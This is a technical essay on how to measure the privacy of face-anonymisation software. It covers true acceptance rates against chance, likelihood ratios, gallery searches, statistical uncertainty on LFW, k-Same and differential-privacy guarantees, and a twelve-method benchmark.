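If an anonymiser worked perfectly, an altered face would resemble the person in the original no more than it resembled anybody else. The recogniser would then score mated pairs just as it scores pairs of strangers, and at any threshold it would accept the same share of both. The chance level for TAR is therefore the FMR. At an FMR of 0.001, perfect anonymisation gives a TAR of 0.001, or about 3 of LFW's 3,000 mated pairs, and a TAR of 0.038 is 38 times chance.

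Papers often compare the TAR with zero instead of with the FMR, the rate expected by chance. Maximov and colleagues measured TARs of 0.034 and 0.019 for CIAGAN with their two FaceNets, averaged them to 2.65 per cent, and concluded that even a near-flawless system "would completely fail to find the true identities". Those TARs are 34 and 19 times chance. Wei, Yu and Zhao's survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) gives the goal as a formula in which the probability that a recogniser matches the altered face to any person should be approximately zero. A recogniser with a threshold cannot reach zero, because it accepts strangers at the FMR whatever the anonymiser does. The formula also sets no cutoff for "approximately zero", so one reader could pass a TAR of 0.038 and another could fail it.

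*Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, lists a measure called "membership advantage", the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is zero when an attacker does no better than chance. The equivalent for Gafni and colleagues' result is 0.038 − 0.001 = 0.037, against 0.985 for the unaltered photographs. The difference makes the leak look tiny, while the ratio of the two rates, 38, makes it look large. The difference measures how many more people the attacker matches than chance would give, and the ratio measures how far the attacker can trust each match.

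### What a single match is worth

The ratio comes from Bayes' rule. Let $M$ be the event that two photographs show the same person, and $A$ the event that the recogniser accepts them. The attacker's odds after a match are

$$\frac{P(M\mid A)}{P(\text{not }M\mid A)} = \frac{P(A\mid M)}{P(A\mid \text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)} = \frac{\mathrm{TAR}}{\mathrm{FMR}}\times\text{prior odds}$$

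TAR divided by FMR is the likelihood ratio of a match. A match multiplies the attacker's prior odds that two images show the same person by this ratio.

If the employer has one named suspect, and other evidence gives an even chance that the suspect made the video, the prior odds are 1 to 1. A match raises them to 38 to 1, a probability of 38/39, or about 97 per cent. If the employer has no suspect and compares the video with one person picked from 1,000 equally likely employees, the prior odds are 1 to 999. A match raises them to 38 to 999, a probability of about 4 per cent. The table shows the results for other prior odds and adds the unaltered photographs, whose ratio is 986.

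| Probability before the match | After a match, altered photograph | After a match, unaltered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

In the top row, anonymisation hardly changes how strongly a match points to the suspect, but it cuts the rate of true matches from 98.6 per cent to 3.8 per cent. The employer also learns almost nothing from a rejection. The likelihood ratio for a rejection is 0.962/0.999, or 0.96, which moves an even chance to 49 per cent. With unaltered photographs, a rejection would have cut an even chance to about 1 per cent and nearly cleared the suspect.

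A stricter threshold lowers the TAR but can raise the ratio of TAR to FMR. For CIAGAN in the comparison above, as the FMR goes from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001, the TAR falls from 0.161 to 0.041 to 0.013, while the ratio rises from 16 to 41 to 130. An attacker with many videos might prefer the strictest threshold because it gives fewer but more reliable matches. A paper that reports only the TAR leaves out this gain in reliability, which makes the strictest threshold look the safest.

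All this assumes that the false match rate is also 0.001 for altered faces, which may not be true if the threshold was set on ordinary photographs.

Researchers disagree about whether to leave out the prior odds. Carlini and colleagues prefer the two rates to precision, the share of positive answers that are correct, because the rates do not depend on how common members are in the population, which is often unknown. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that reporting true positives at a low false-positive rate overlooks how rare members usually are. For faces, both points seem right. Testers cannot know whether an attacker will have one suspect or a million, so they cannot report a single precision figure. But a reader who sees only "38 times chance" may assume the top row of the table applies when the threat matches the bottom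 row. Reporting a few rows of the table would prevent this misreading and take almost no computation.

### Searching a large gallery

An attacker without a suspect compares the altered face with everyone in a gallery. With $N$ people and a fixed threshold, the expected number of false matches is $N\times\mathrm{FMR}$. In a gallery of a million at an FMR of 0.001, each search brings about 1,000 false matches, and the right person is among them only 3.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one false match is

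$$P(\text{at least one false match}) = 1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N$$

At a false match rate of 0.001, the chance that a face falsely matches at least one person in a gallery is about 10 per cent for a gallery of 100, 63 per cent for 1,000 and almost 100 per cent for 10,000, assuming the comparisons are independent.

The formula treats the $N$ comparisons as independent, but they aren't, because they all involve the same altered face. If that face resembles a common type, it will match many people in the gallery, and if it is unusual it may match nobody. The expected number of false matches is still $N\times\mathrm{FMR}$, but more searches return none than the formula predicts, and the rest return longer lists. A staff directory full of people of the speaker's age and sex will also produce more false matches than LFW's randomly drawn strangers.

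Attackers can adapt to a large gallery by tightening the threshold or by reading only the top of a ranked list. Wang, Otto and Jain (2015), in *Face Search at Scale*, tried the second approach with unaltered photographs of the brothers behind the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Their system ranked a photograph of the younger brother first in a gallery of 5 million faces and eighth in one of 80 million, which held sixteen times as many strangers who might resemble him.

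When a search returns one name from a gallery of $N$ people, the probability of a correct match by chance is 1 in $N$. A recognition rate of 1 per cent is therefore no better than chance in a gallery of 100 people, but a hundred times chance in a gallery of 10,000. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2023), a study of how to evaluate anonymised biometric data, reduced the number of people in its face test and found that recognition rose for every anonymisation method.

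The formula also applies to generated faces, which are searched against the training photographs. At the FMR of 0.0001 that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used, each face from a generator trained on CASIA-WebFace would match about 49 of the 494,414 training photographs by chance. Even if each of the 10,575 people in the dataset counted only once, about 65 per cent of generated faces would match somebody by chance. A generator that copied nobody would therefore have roughly the same match rate as they found, which was near 100 per cent.

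### How many pairs the number rests on

At an FMR of 0.001, the three most similar pairs of strangers in LFW set the threshold, or 2.7 pairs if the tester uses nine of the ten subsets. A different sample of strangers would have given a different threshold.

If a test on 3,000 independent pairs produces no false matches, we can conclude only that the true false match rate is probably below about 0.001. At a true rate of $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is still 5 per cent when $p$ is 0.001. With three false matches, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 0.00034 to 0.0029. Taking the TAR of 0.038 as exact, the likelihood ratio could then be anywhere from about 13 to about 110. With an even prior, the employer's 97 per cent becomes anything from 93 to 99 per cent, which hardly matters. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the 4 per cent becomes anything from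 1 to 10 per cent.

The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because those calculations assume that no photograph appears twice. LFW's 6,000 pairs would need 12,000 images if none repeated, but Wang and colleagues count only 7,701 different ones. Fogliato, Patil and Perona studied the effect of ignoring such repeats in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023). In one simulation, they gave two algorithms the same true error rate and tested them on 50 people with five images each. Three of the six common ways of computing an interval could have led a tester to declare one algorithm worse than the other. They recommend Wilson intervals adjusted for repeated images.

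Fogliato and colleagues also describe how to compute an interval for the false non-match rate at a fixed FMR. The tester computes an interval for the FMR, finds the thresholds that correspond to its two ends, and computes an interval for the false non-match rate at each threshold. The final interval runs from the lowest to the highest value in these two intervals. On LFW the thresholds for FMRs of 0.00034 and 0.0029 may be far apart, so the range for an anonymiser's TAR would be much wider than the usual ± range.

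The photographs in LFW allow a much finer test than its standard pairs do. Liao, in *Benchmark of Large-scale Unconstrained Face Recognition*, calls evaluation at low false accept rates with the standard pairs "not statistically sound" and proposes the BLUFR protocol, which compares all the photographs in each test set with one another. Each of its ten trials has on average 156,915 mated and 46,960,863 non-mated scores. At an FMR of 0.001, about 47,000 pairs of strangers score above the threshold, and at an FMR of one in a million, about 47 do. The scores are not independent, because they come from about 9,700 photographs of some 4,250 people and each photograph is used in thousands of comparisons. But the threshold no longer depends on only three pairs. An anonymiser would have to process each photograph only once, and the comparisons after that take little computation.

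Recognisers score lower under BLUFR than on the standard pairs. *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2014), which introduced CASIA-WebFace, reports a network with 97.73 per cent accuracy on the standard pairs and a TAR of 80.26 per cent at an FMR of 0.001 under BLUFR. Wang and colleagues tested a commercial product that had 90.35 per cent accuracy and a TAR of 58.56 per cent on the same two measures. Most of the gap probably comes from the change of measure rather than the extra pairs. As Liao points out, an accuracy of 97 per cent can go with a false accept rate of 3 per cent, which is thirty times 0.001.

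Even with many pairs, measuring very low false match rates requires nearly perfect labels. In *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), Google's researchers held back a million images, split them into five sets and compared 100,000 images with another 100,000 in each, or 10 billion pairs per set. On a smaller, hand-checked set of personal photographs, the validation rate still dropped sharply below an FMR of 0.0001. Schroff and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong labels, and note that a single mislabelled image can noticeably shift the curve there.

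### What the ± figures mean

Sandberg's test script prints a TAR of 0.98367 ± 0.00948 for the network trained on VGGFace2, and Gafni and colleagues report 0.986 ± 0.010 in the same form. The script computes the TAR for each of LFW's ten subsets, then prints the mean and standard deviation of the ten results.

The ± 0.09 in Google's accuracy of 99.63 ± 0.09 per cent is the standard error of the mean, which estimates how far the mean itself may be off. For ten subsets, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The ± 0.25 in Sandberg's accuracy of 99.65 ± 0.25 per cent is a standard deviation, so the standard error is about 0.08, close to Google's. The BLUFR figures are the mean minus one standard deviation.

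If the ± figures for the two anonymisers are also standard deviations, CIAGAN's lead over Gafni and colleagues' software is less than one standard error when FaceNet is trained on VGGFace2 and nearly four standard errors when it is trained on CASIA-WebFace.

The ± on a true acceptance rate leaves out most of the uncertainty in the threshold. When a tester sets the threshold for each subset using the other nine, any two of the ten thresholds are based on eight of the same subsets, so the same few pairs of strangers who look alike determine nearly all of them. The ten results can agree closely and still all be too high or all be too low.

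Even the reported spread grows quickly at low false match rates. Idiap's *LFW Dataset*, a results page from a Swiss research institute, includes a harder test in which the recogniser must also detect when a person is not in the gallery. FaceNet identified 98.37 per cent of people at a false alarm rate of 0.01, with a spread of 0.82 across the ten subsets. At 0.001 it identified 93.13 per cent, with a spread of 3.71.

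### The people behind the average

A TAR of 0.038 could mean that the recogniser has a 3.8 per cent chance of matching any photograph, whoever is in it, or that it always matches 3.8 per cent of people and never matches the rest. In the second case the software fails some of its users completely, as in Carlini and colleagues' attack A.

LFW has too few mated pairs to distinguish these cases, with fewer than two per person on average. A test would need dozens of photographs of each person, and its result would be the distribution of match rates across people, which would show, for instance, what share of them the recogniser matches more than half the time.

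Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, measured how easily an attacker could link anonymised speech to its speaker for nearly 5,000 people. The results were highly polarised, with some speakers easy to re-identify and others hard. Which speakers were easy to re-identify changed with the anonymiser, the attacker and the amount of speech available.

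The little evidence on faces points the same way. In Gafni and colleagues' gallery search, the lower-resolution version of their software hid Scarlett Johansson best, with a median rank of 9,012, but her rank fell to 4,493 with the higher-resolution version. Steven Yeun's rank also fell, from 5,806 to 1,069, while Selena Gomez's rose from 2,256 to 8,058. Six celebrities are too few to prove anything, but someone well hidden by one version of such software could not assume that the next would hide them as well.

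### When the rate falls below chance

A TAR below the FMR may indicate a privacy leak, even though it looks like perfect privacy. Gafni and colleagues' training loss contains the term $-\lambda\,\ell$, where $\ell$ is the difference between the embeddings of the new face and the real person, and $\lambda$ is an adjustable weight that sets how strongly the face is altered. With a large enough weight, the new face could end up farther from the real person than a typical stranger is. The recogniser would then accept a smaller share of mated pairs than of pairs of strangers.

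An attacker who noticed this could reverse the test and look for the person whose face is unusually unlike the altered one. Suppose that only 1 per cent of strangers score below some very low similarity, but 30 per cent of mated pairs do. A score that low would have a likelihood ratio of 30, almost as high as a match in the earlier example, even though the TAR at the usual threshold could be zero. The FaceNet results on LFW were above chance, so the software did not overshoot in this way with that recogniser.

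The simple attack on the image classifier found no training pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. But when it guessed that the 1 per cent of pictures with the largest error were not training pictures, it was right every time. In face recognition, ruling people out is also useful because it shortens the list of candidates.

In general, the information lies in the ratio at each particular score $s$:

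$$\Lambda(s)=\frac{p(s\mid \text{mated})}{p(s\mid \text{non-mated})}$$

Carlini and colleagues base their attack on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that the best test at a given false-positive rate accepts whenever the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ is high enough. Accepting whenever the similarity $s$ is high enough is equivalent only if $\Lambda$ rises with $s$. That is a fair assumption for ordinary photographs, but it may fail for an anonymiser that makes faces less similar to their owners.

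After anonymisation, a given recogniser's scores contain no information about identity only if $\Lambda(s)$ is 1 at every score, so that mated and non-mated pairs have the same distribution. A TAR at one threshold tests this at only one point. Even if the TAR equalled the false match rate at every threshold, the result would cover only that recogniser, which is one reason some researchers prefer guarantees by construction. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of true positives against false positives, on a logarithmic scale so that the low rates are visible. For an anonymiser, the tester would also need to plot the curve with the similarity reversed, because the first curve squeezes the most dissimilar pairs into its top-right corner.

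## Four views of what the score proves

Gafni and colleagues present a TAR of 0.038 as a success, but a sceptic can answer that it is 38 times chance. Both are right about the arithmetic, but they disagree about what a recognition score can prove. Researchers take four positions on that question. Many largely accept the standard test. Some think that a low score makes the software look more private than it is. Others think that a high score can signal a leak where there is none. A smaller group, whose work on faces goes back to 2003, doubts that any measured rate can show a face to be anonymous and looks for mathematical guarantees instead.

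### The case for the standard test

People who want to put a name to a face will nearly always use existing software. An employer or a stalker can run a photograph through a search engine in a minute, but few could train a neural network. A test with an off-the-shelf recogniser reproduces that behaviour, and its low false match rate reflects the searcher's need for matches reliable enough to act on.

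Wei and colleagues, whose 2026 survey covers 112 anonymisation methods, call recognisers in the role of attacker the "most direct" way to assess privacy. TAR at a fixed FMR, usually 0.001 or 0.0001, comes first in their list of metrics. Several of the others are close relatives:

- The attack success rate is the metric that papers report most often, for about 36 per cent of methods. For software that only hides a face, it is the share of mated pairs that the recogniser rejects, so a TAR of 0.038 is a success rate of 96.2 per cent. It tells a reader as much as the TAR if the paper also gives the FMR, and much less if it doesn't.
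- The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the recogniser wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. It approaches 50 per cent when the recogniser can only guess.
- Rank-N accuracy is the share of searches in which the right person appears among the first N results.

Privacy measures that don't use a recogniser can fail to show whether a person can still be identified. A few methods in the survey count a large change in the pixels as evidence of privacy, but a photographic negative differs from the original in almost every pixel and still shows the same person. In *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003) used an early recogniser to match pixelated faces to the original photographs, and it still identified 99 per cent of them.

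The test is also easy to run and the same for everybody. Wei and colleagues found 66 datasets and 69 metrics in the papers they reviewed, and 60 of those metrics were each used by fewer than one method in ten. A public recogniser run on public pairs is one of the few tests that two laboratories can share. Attacks tailored to each anonymiser would lose this comparability, because the score would depend partly on the attacker's skill, and a weak attack would make a bad anonymiser look good. Wei and colleagues again propose TAR at a fixed FMR, alongside distances between embeddings, for the common benchmark they hope the field will build.

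The claim that the score measures protection against searches people can run today is modest and hard to dispute. A paper claims too much when it drops the limit to today's searches and calls the faces anonymous.

### The case that a low score promises too much

*A False Sense of Privacy* traces the problem to the test's origin. Recognition researchers designed the test to measure how good their recognisers were, so they made it difficult, with many people, poor pictures and faces that are hard to tell apart. Makers of anonymisers then adopted it. These conditions make the test easy for an anonymiser, because a recogniser that already performs poorly is easier to defeat. *A False Sense of Privacy* therefore recommends testing with a small group of people who look clearly different and an attacker with every advantage that a real one might have.

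One such advantage is knowing that the face is altered. Suppose that software cuts every face into 64 squares and always shuffles them in the same order. The TAR of a recogniser trained on ordinary faces would drop to about the FMR, so the software would get top marks on the standard test. Yet every pixel of the original is still in the picture, and anyone who works out the order can restore the face perfectly.

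*Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2024) describes how little an attacker needs to undo anonymisation. If a social media site anonymises bystanders' faces before publishing pictures, an attacker can upload a public collection of face photographs, download the altered versions, and train a neural network on the thousands of matching pairs to reverse the alteration, without knowing how the software works. Cryptographers routinely plan for such attackers. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system must stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key, and most anonymisers have no key.

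Todt and colleagues conclude that anonymisation must be a one-way function, one that nobody can reverse. By that standard, a test shows very little if the attacker is unaware of the anonymisation. In their experiments, 11 of 15 anonymisers were at least partly reversible.

The score may also depend on the choice of recogniser, since a faint pattern like TI-DIM's may mislead one network but not another. *How Private is Private?* therefore averages its identity score over three recognisers. *A False Sense of Privacy* adds that the recogniser that does best on clean photographs is not necessarily the best on altered ones, because it was not designed for them.

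Time also favours the attacker. The weights of Sandberg's best-known FaceNet date from 2018. A photograph published in 2026 may still be online in 2040, when someone can search it with that year's software, and the person in it cannot strengthen the alteration after publication. The protection has to hold against the best attack for as long as the picture exists, but a test with an old recogniser only measures it against one of the weakest.

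Critics of this kind mostly keep the measure and want a stronger attacker. Some researchers hold both positions. Wei, Yu and Zhao wrote the survey that puts TAR first, and all three also co-wrote *How Private is Private?*. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop testing, because a tester who has tried five attacks can report the most successful one, but a sixth may do better.

### The case that a high score can be a false alarm

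For generated faces, the opposite worry is that a match may overstate leakage. In a large enough collection, most faces closely resemble the face of someone unrelated. If a stranger's photograph matches yours at the threshold, nobody concludes that the stranger's face leaks your identity. Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue that researchers should apply the same reasoning to generated faces.

A threshold set on random pairs is unsuitable for judging nearest neighbours, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose a different baseline. For each real person, they find the most similar other real person in the collection. If real strangers are as close to one another as the generated faces are to real people, the closeness reflects how similar human faces naturally are, and the test has not found a leak. They found that the usual procedure indicates leakage even from photographs that a generator was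 never trained on, and named this phantom leakage.

A generator is also supposed to resemble its training data. Its makers want it to learn how noses, skin and wrinkles vary in a population, and a model whose faces were far from every real face would be a poor one. A count of faces above a threshold includes both faces that resemble real people because of this intended learning and faces that wrongly reproduce one person.

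False alarms also do harm. If a test fails every artificial dataset, researchers can't use it to choose the safer one, and anyone who would rather keep training recognisers on real photographs taken without consent can use the result as an argument. Borsukiewicz and colleagues' own measure still points to leakage in three of nine datasets, and they do not conclude that generators are safe.

Resemblance between strangers matters little for anonymised faces when the test uses labels to choose which pairs to compare, because at a TAR of 38 times chance, coincidence explains few of the accepted pairs. It becomes important when an attacker searches a whole gallery.

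The argument by Borsukiewicz and colleagues is also limited because it addresses only whether a generator has reproduced somebody from its training data. The generator's output could also harm somebody who merely looks similar. If a search for a scammer's invented portrait turns up a Flickr user's name, that user has a problem whether or not the model copied anything. A raw match rate may be a better guide to this kind of harm.

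### The case that only a guarantee will do

A test measures what one attacker achieved. *Why the k in k-anonymity does not reflect any re-identification probability*, an essay about data tables, makes this point in criticizing people who try to re-identify their own data and are reassured when they fail. The share they re-identify is a lower bound on the risk, and unless it is large, it reflects their skill more than the data. The same is true of a true acceptance rate of 0.038 or 0.001.

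On this view, testers should examine the procedure that alters the faces, not a recogniser's score on them, and prove that no recogniser can do better than some stated rate. Newton and colleagues thought such a proof would be useful because a law could then prescribe the rate. Their k-Same, published as a report in 2003 and a journal article in 2005, was the first procedure of this kind for faces. The Data Privacy Lab's *De-identifying Video Data Demonstration* (2003) states that its limit holds for recognition software "no matter how good it may become".

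### How k-Same works

The idea comes from k-anonymity, a rule that each record in a data table must look the same as at least $k-1$ others. Applying it to faces takes four steps.

1. Collect a set of face pictures with exactly one picture per person, all lined up in the same position.
2. Pick any face and find the $k$ faces most similar to it, counting the face itself.
3. Average those $k$ pictures pixel by pixel, and release $k$ copies of the average in their place.
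4. Remove the $k$ originals from the set and start again. When fewer than $2k$ faces remain, average all of them together.

With 200 people and $k=5$, the software releases 40 different faces, each in five identical copies. Suppose an attacker correctly works out which five people went into one average. Because the copies are identical, the attacker can't tell which one replaced whom. If the attacker calls all five copies Anna, who is one of the five people, one answer is right and four are wrong. Naming someone outside the group is always wrong. The chance of naming the right person is therefore at most $1/k$, here 20 per cent. The proof doesn't depend on how the recogniser works, so it also covers recognisers that nobody has built yet.

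Newton and colleagues tested k-Same on 805 people from FERET, a US Army-sponsored collection of portraits of volunteers. At each of the six values of $k$ they tried (2, 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100), the recogniser identified less than $1/k$ of the faces.

The bound limits how often an attacker can name the right person, which the TAR does not measure. An average of five faces may look enough like each of the five for a recogniser to accept it as any of them. Suppose this happens for every average, and the recogniser accepts nobody else among the 200. The TAR is then 1, which looks like complete failure. The FMR is 4 in 199, or about 0.02, so the likelihood ratio of a match is about 50. A match therefore raises the attacker's probability from 1 in 200 to 1 in 5, the most the bound allows. So k-Same can satisfy its bound while failing the standard test, and even within the bound a person may be much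 easier to find than before.

### Where the 1/k bound fails

The proof requires one picture per person. In *Towards Real-World Face De-Identification*, Gross and Sweeney applied k-Same to pictures of 203 people, each with three facial expressions, and recognition rates stayed far above $1/k$. This happened because the pictures most similar to a woman's face are often other pictures of her, so with $k=3$ the software may average three of them and release something very close to her own face. Surveillance footage contains hundreds of frames of each passer-by, so the software would first have to work out which frames show the same person.

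k-Same also needs the complete set of faces in advance. Gross and Sweeney contrast an office building, where the staff form a known group, with a street corner, where nobody knows who will walk past next. k-Same cannot directly handle the street corner, or a single photograph that someone wants to post.

Even with a proper set, the attacker's chance of picking the right person is $1/k$ only when the $k$ candidates are equally likely. If there are five candidates and the attacker knows that four were abroad on the day of the recording, the attacker can identify the fifth. Newton and colleagues accept that clothes, behaviour or companions can give a person away. They also point out that an attacker may be able to name all five people behind an average and act against the whole group.

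Someone with enough background knowledge may even be able to undo the averaging. *Why the k in k-anonymity does not reflect any re-identification probability* gives the example of a table that lists two men only as "not young". A reader who knows that the software blurs an age only when it has to can infer that the two ages differ, so one man is middle-aged and the other is old. Averaged faces have the same weakness. An attacker who holds four of the five original pictures can multiply the average by five, subtract the four, and recover the fifth. Because the average is rounded, each recovered pixel may be off by up to 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker still cannot tell which of the five copies belongs to whom, so the $1/k$ bound still technically holds, even though the attacker has recovered a face that the software was supposed to hide.

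### Differential privacy and the true acceptance rate

The essay blames definitions that look only at the released data, since they allow software that always turns the same input into the same output. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced in 2006, places its condition on the software and can be met by useful software only if that software makes random choices. For a face anonymiser $A$, the strictest form says that for any photographs $x$ and $x'$ of two different people, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

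$$P(A(x)\in S)\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(x')\in S)+\delta$$

$\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much the output may depend on who is in the picture, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for rare failures. If both are 0, the output does not depend on who is in the picture.

The limit on the TAR follows in one step. Let $S$ be all the pictures that a recogniser would accept as a match for a certain photograph of Anna. The left side is then the chance that it accepts Anna's altered face as Anna, and the probability on the right is the chance that it accepts a stranger's altered face as Anna. Averaged over many people in Anna's place and many strangers, this becomes

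$$\mathrm{TAR}\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathrm{FMR}+\delta$$

The FMR must be measured at the same threshold as the TAR, on pairs in which one face is altered. At an FMR of 0.001 and a $\delta$ of 0, the limits are as follows.

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest possible TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0027 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.148 |
| 7 | 1,097 | Practically no limit |

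Because $S$ can be any set of pictures, the limit applies to every recogniser, including one that an attacker has trained on the altered faces. When $\delta$ is 0, it also caps the likelihood ratio at $e^{\varepsilon}$ for every possible score, so an attacker can't get around it by looking for people who are unusually unlike the altered face. With $\varepsilon=1$, a 50 per cent chance can rise to at most 73 per cent.

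$\delta$ must also be far smaller than the FMR. At $\delta=0.01$, the guarantee would allow a TAR of 0.011 even with $\varepsilon=0$, which is eleven times chance. The guarantee also weakens with each picture of the same person if the software makes fresh random choices for each one, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. Ten photographs at $\varepsilon=1$ have a combined guarantee of only $\varepsilon=10$, which rules out almost nothing.

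Even believers in guarantees can use the standard test to refute a guarantee, though no measurement can establish one. For a given $\delta$, the formula turns the TAR and FMR into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. If the true TAR is 0.038 at an FMR of 0.001, the software cannot satisfy the definition with $\delta=0$ for any $\varepsilon$ below about 3.6, the natural logarithm of 38.

### What a guarantee costs

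When Newton and colleagues averaged two faces, each face changed by the equivalent of 19 brightness levels per pixel, compared with 123 for blacking it out. But pictures never line up perfectly, and the mismatch leaves ghostly double outlines that get worse as $k$ grows. *Model-Based Face De-Identification* (Gross, Sweeney and colleagues, 2006) removed these outlines by fitting a mathematical model of shape and texture to each face and averaging the models' settings. A classifier could then read facial expressions better than from blurred faces. However, Gross and colleagues had to mark the fitting points by hand on all 498 pictures, and they averaged only faces that already had the same expression.

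Some loss is unavoidable, since 200 people with $k=5$ share 40 faces. Wei and colleagues say k-anonymity methods offer formal guarantees but limited usefulness and image quality. They report that newer generative anonymisers, most of which lack such guarantees, preserve more than 90 per cent of attributes such as age or expression.

Differential privacy more directly limits what an altered face can keep. Suppose researchers want altered faces to keep their owner's apparent age, and 95 per cent of the outputs for an old man look old. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, at least 35 per cent of the outputs for a young man must then look old too, whatever the design, because 0.95 divided by 2.7 is 0.35. At $\varepsilon=5$ this minimum falls below 1 per cent, so altered faces can keep apparent age, but the guarantee then permits a TAR of 0.148, higher than Gafni and colleagues measured without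 any guarantee. The makers could leave age out of the guarantee and publish it, but an attacker could then use it to narrow down whose face it is.

### Where the views part

The positions disagree on five questions, and experiments bear on all of them.

1. Is the recogniser strong enough, and is it independent of the software under test? Defenders of the standard test are content with a well-known network, and critics suspect that an old or single one is easy to fool.
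2. Does the attacker know how the software altered the faces? The fixed shuffle of 64 squares shows how much can depend on this.
3. Do the threshold and the image pairs fit the faces under test? News photographs of random strangers may be a poor guide to altered faces, or to the few people whom an attacker really suspects.
4. When does closeness to a real face count as leakage? A raw match count and a comparison with real strangers can give opposite verdicts on the same dataset.
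5. Does a machine match stand for a person being identifiable?

The fourth view questions an assumption the first three share, that a recogniser's result settles whether a person can be identified. Supporters of those three views disagree about which recogniser to run, against whom and at what threshold. But a colleague may recognise the speaker in an anonymised video by their voice or the room behind them, even when the true acceptance rate is zero. And a confident match doesn't identify anyone if the attacker's gallery has no name for the face.

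## Is the recogniser strong enough and independent of what it tests?

FaceNet produced the true acceptance rates of 0.038 for Gafni and colleagues' software and 0.034 for CIAGAN. A test with such a network can be misleading if the network is too weak and misses faces that a newer one would match. It can also be misleading if the network resembles the one that the anonymiser was trained to fool, because its failure to match faces is then only weak evidence that other recognisers would fail too.

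### Twelve anonymisers against newer recognisers

*How Private is Private?* (October 2026) has the broadest comparison with newer recognisers. Its test set, UTILFACE, draws on about 70 million photographs from four web collections: WebFace42M, Glint360K, MS1MV2 and MegaFace. The set leaves out blurred pictures, includes small ones enlarged with face-restoration software, and has about 150 people for each combination of two genders and seven ethnic groups. In total it contains 99,928 images of 2,069 people.

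The test covered twelve anonymisers. Five (MI-FGSM, PGD, TI-DIM, TIP-IM and Chameleon) add a pattern to the pixels, computed to mislead recognisers. Another five use a generator trained against a network that detects fakes. CIAGAN replaces the face, AMT-GAN and Adv-Makeup add make-up to it, G²Face hides it reversibly, and DeID-rPPG is designed to preserve the pulse that software can read from skin colour. The last two, DiffAM and WeakenDiff, use diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step.

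The recognisers were ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace, with their similarity scores combined into one. Their thresholds were set using 3 million non-mated pairs of unaltered images. The recognisers compared each altered face with the photograph it was made from, and the first column of figures gives the share of faces they no longer accepted.

| Method | Faces hidden at FMR 0.001 | TAR at FMR 0.01 | TAR at FMR 0.001 | TAR at FMR 0.0001 |
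|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIAGAN | 95.9% | 0.161 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| TI-DIM | 93.5% | 0.141 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| TIP-IM | 93.0% | 0.144 | 0.070 | 0.033 |
| Chameleon | 27.0% | 0.812 | 0.730 | 0.649 |
| MI-FGSM | 8.0% | 0.923 | 0.920 | 0.916 |
| PGD | 7.9% | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.919 |
| G²Face | 1.0% | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.967 |
| DiffAM | 0.4% | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| AMT-GAN | 0.2% | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
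| WeakenDiff | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Adv-Makeup | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeID-rPPG | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only three of the twelve methods hide more than 90 per cent of faces at a false match rate of 0.001. CIAGAN (2020) hides the most, while DiffAM (2024) and WeakenDiff (2025) hide under 1 per cent. The true acceptance rates for the top three are still 41 to 70 times what chance would give.

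In the rows for MI-FGSM and PGD, a hundredfold stricter threshold hides almost no additional faces. This suggests that the noise works completely on about one face in twelve and hardly at all on the rest.

### The combined score and the demographic groups

The researchers also combine privacy and usefulness in one score, HiFD. It has five components $c_i$ between 0 and 1. One is privacy and one is picture quality. The other three measure what survives of visible traits such as age and expression, of subtle cues such as gaze, and of the pulse signal. With equal weights, HiFD is the harmonic mean

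$$\mathrm{HiFD} = \frac{5}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} 1/c_i}$$

so one component near 0 pulls the whole score towards 0. Adv-Makeup, which changes only the area around the eyes, has the highest ordinary average of the twelve methods, 0.673, and the lowest HiFD, 0.056. TIP-IM leads with 0.607. CIAGAN reaches only 0.369, mainly because its pictures are of poor quality and keep little of the pulse signal.

HiFD varied little between demographic groups. Each method's scores differed by at most 0.035 between men and women and by at most 0.064 across the seven ethnic groups, compared with a gap of 0.55 between the best and worst methods. PGD, Chameleon, MI-FGSM and DiffAM had the widest ethnic gaps, and the researchers suspect that these methods depend on local skin tone. When privacy gets half the total weight, the widest ethnic gap rises to 0.075, for Chameleon.

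They conclude that the methods work about equally well across demographic groups, but a score that combines privacy with expression preservation can't show this for privacy alone. A method that hides one group less well but preserves that group's expressions better could get the same combined score for every group. Measuring TAR separately for each group would test privacy directly. Each group would also need its own threshold, because a recogniser that gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers in one group will have a higher FMR for that group at a shared threshold.

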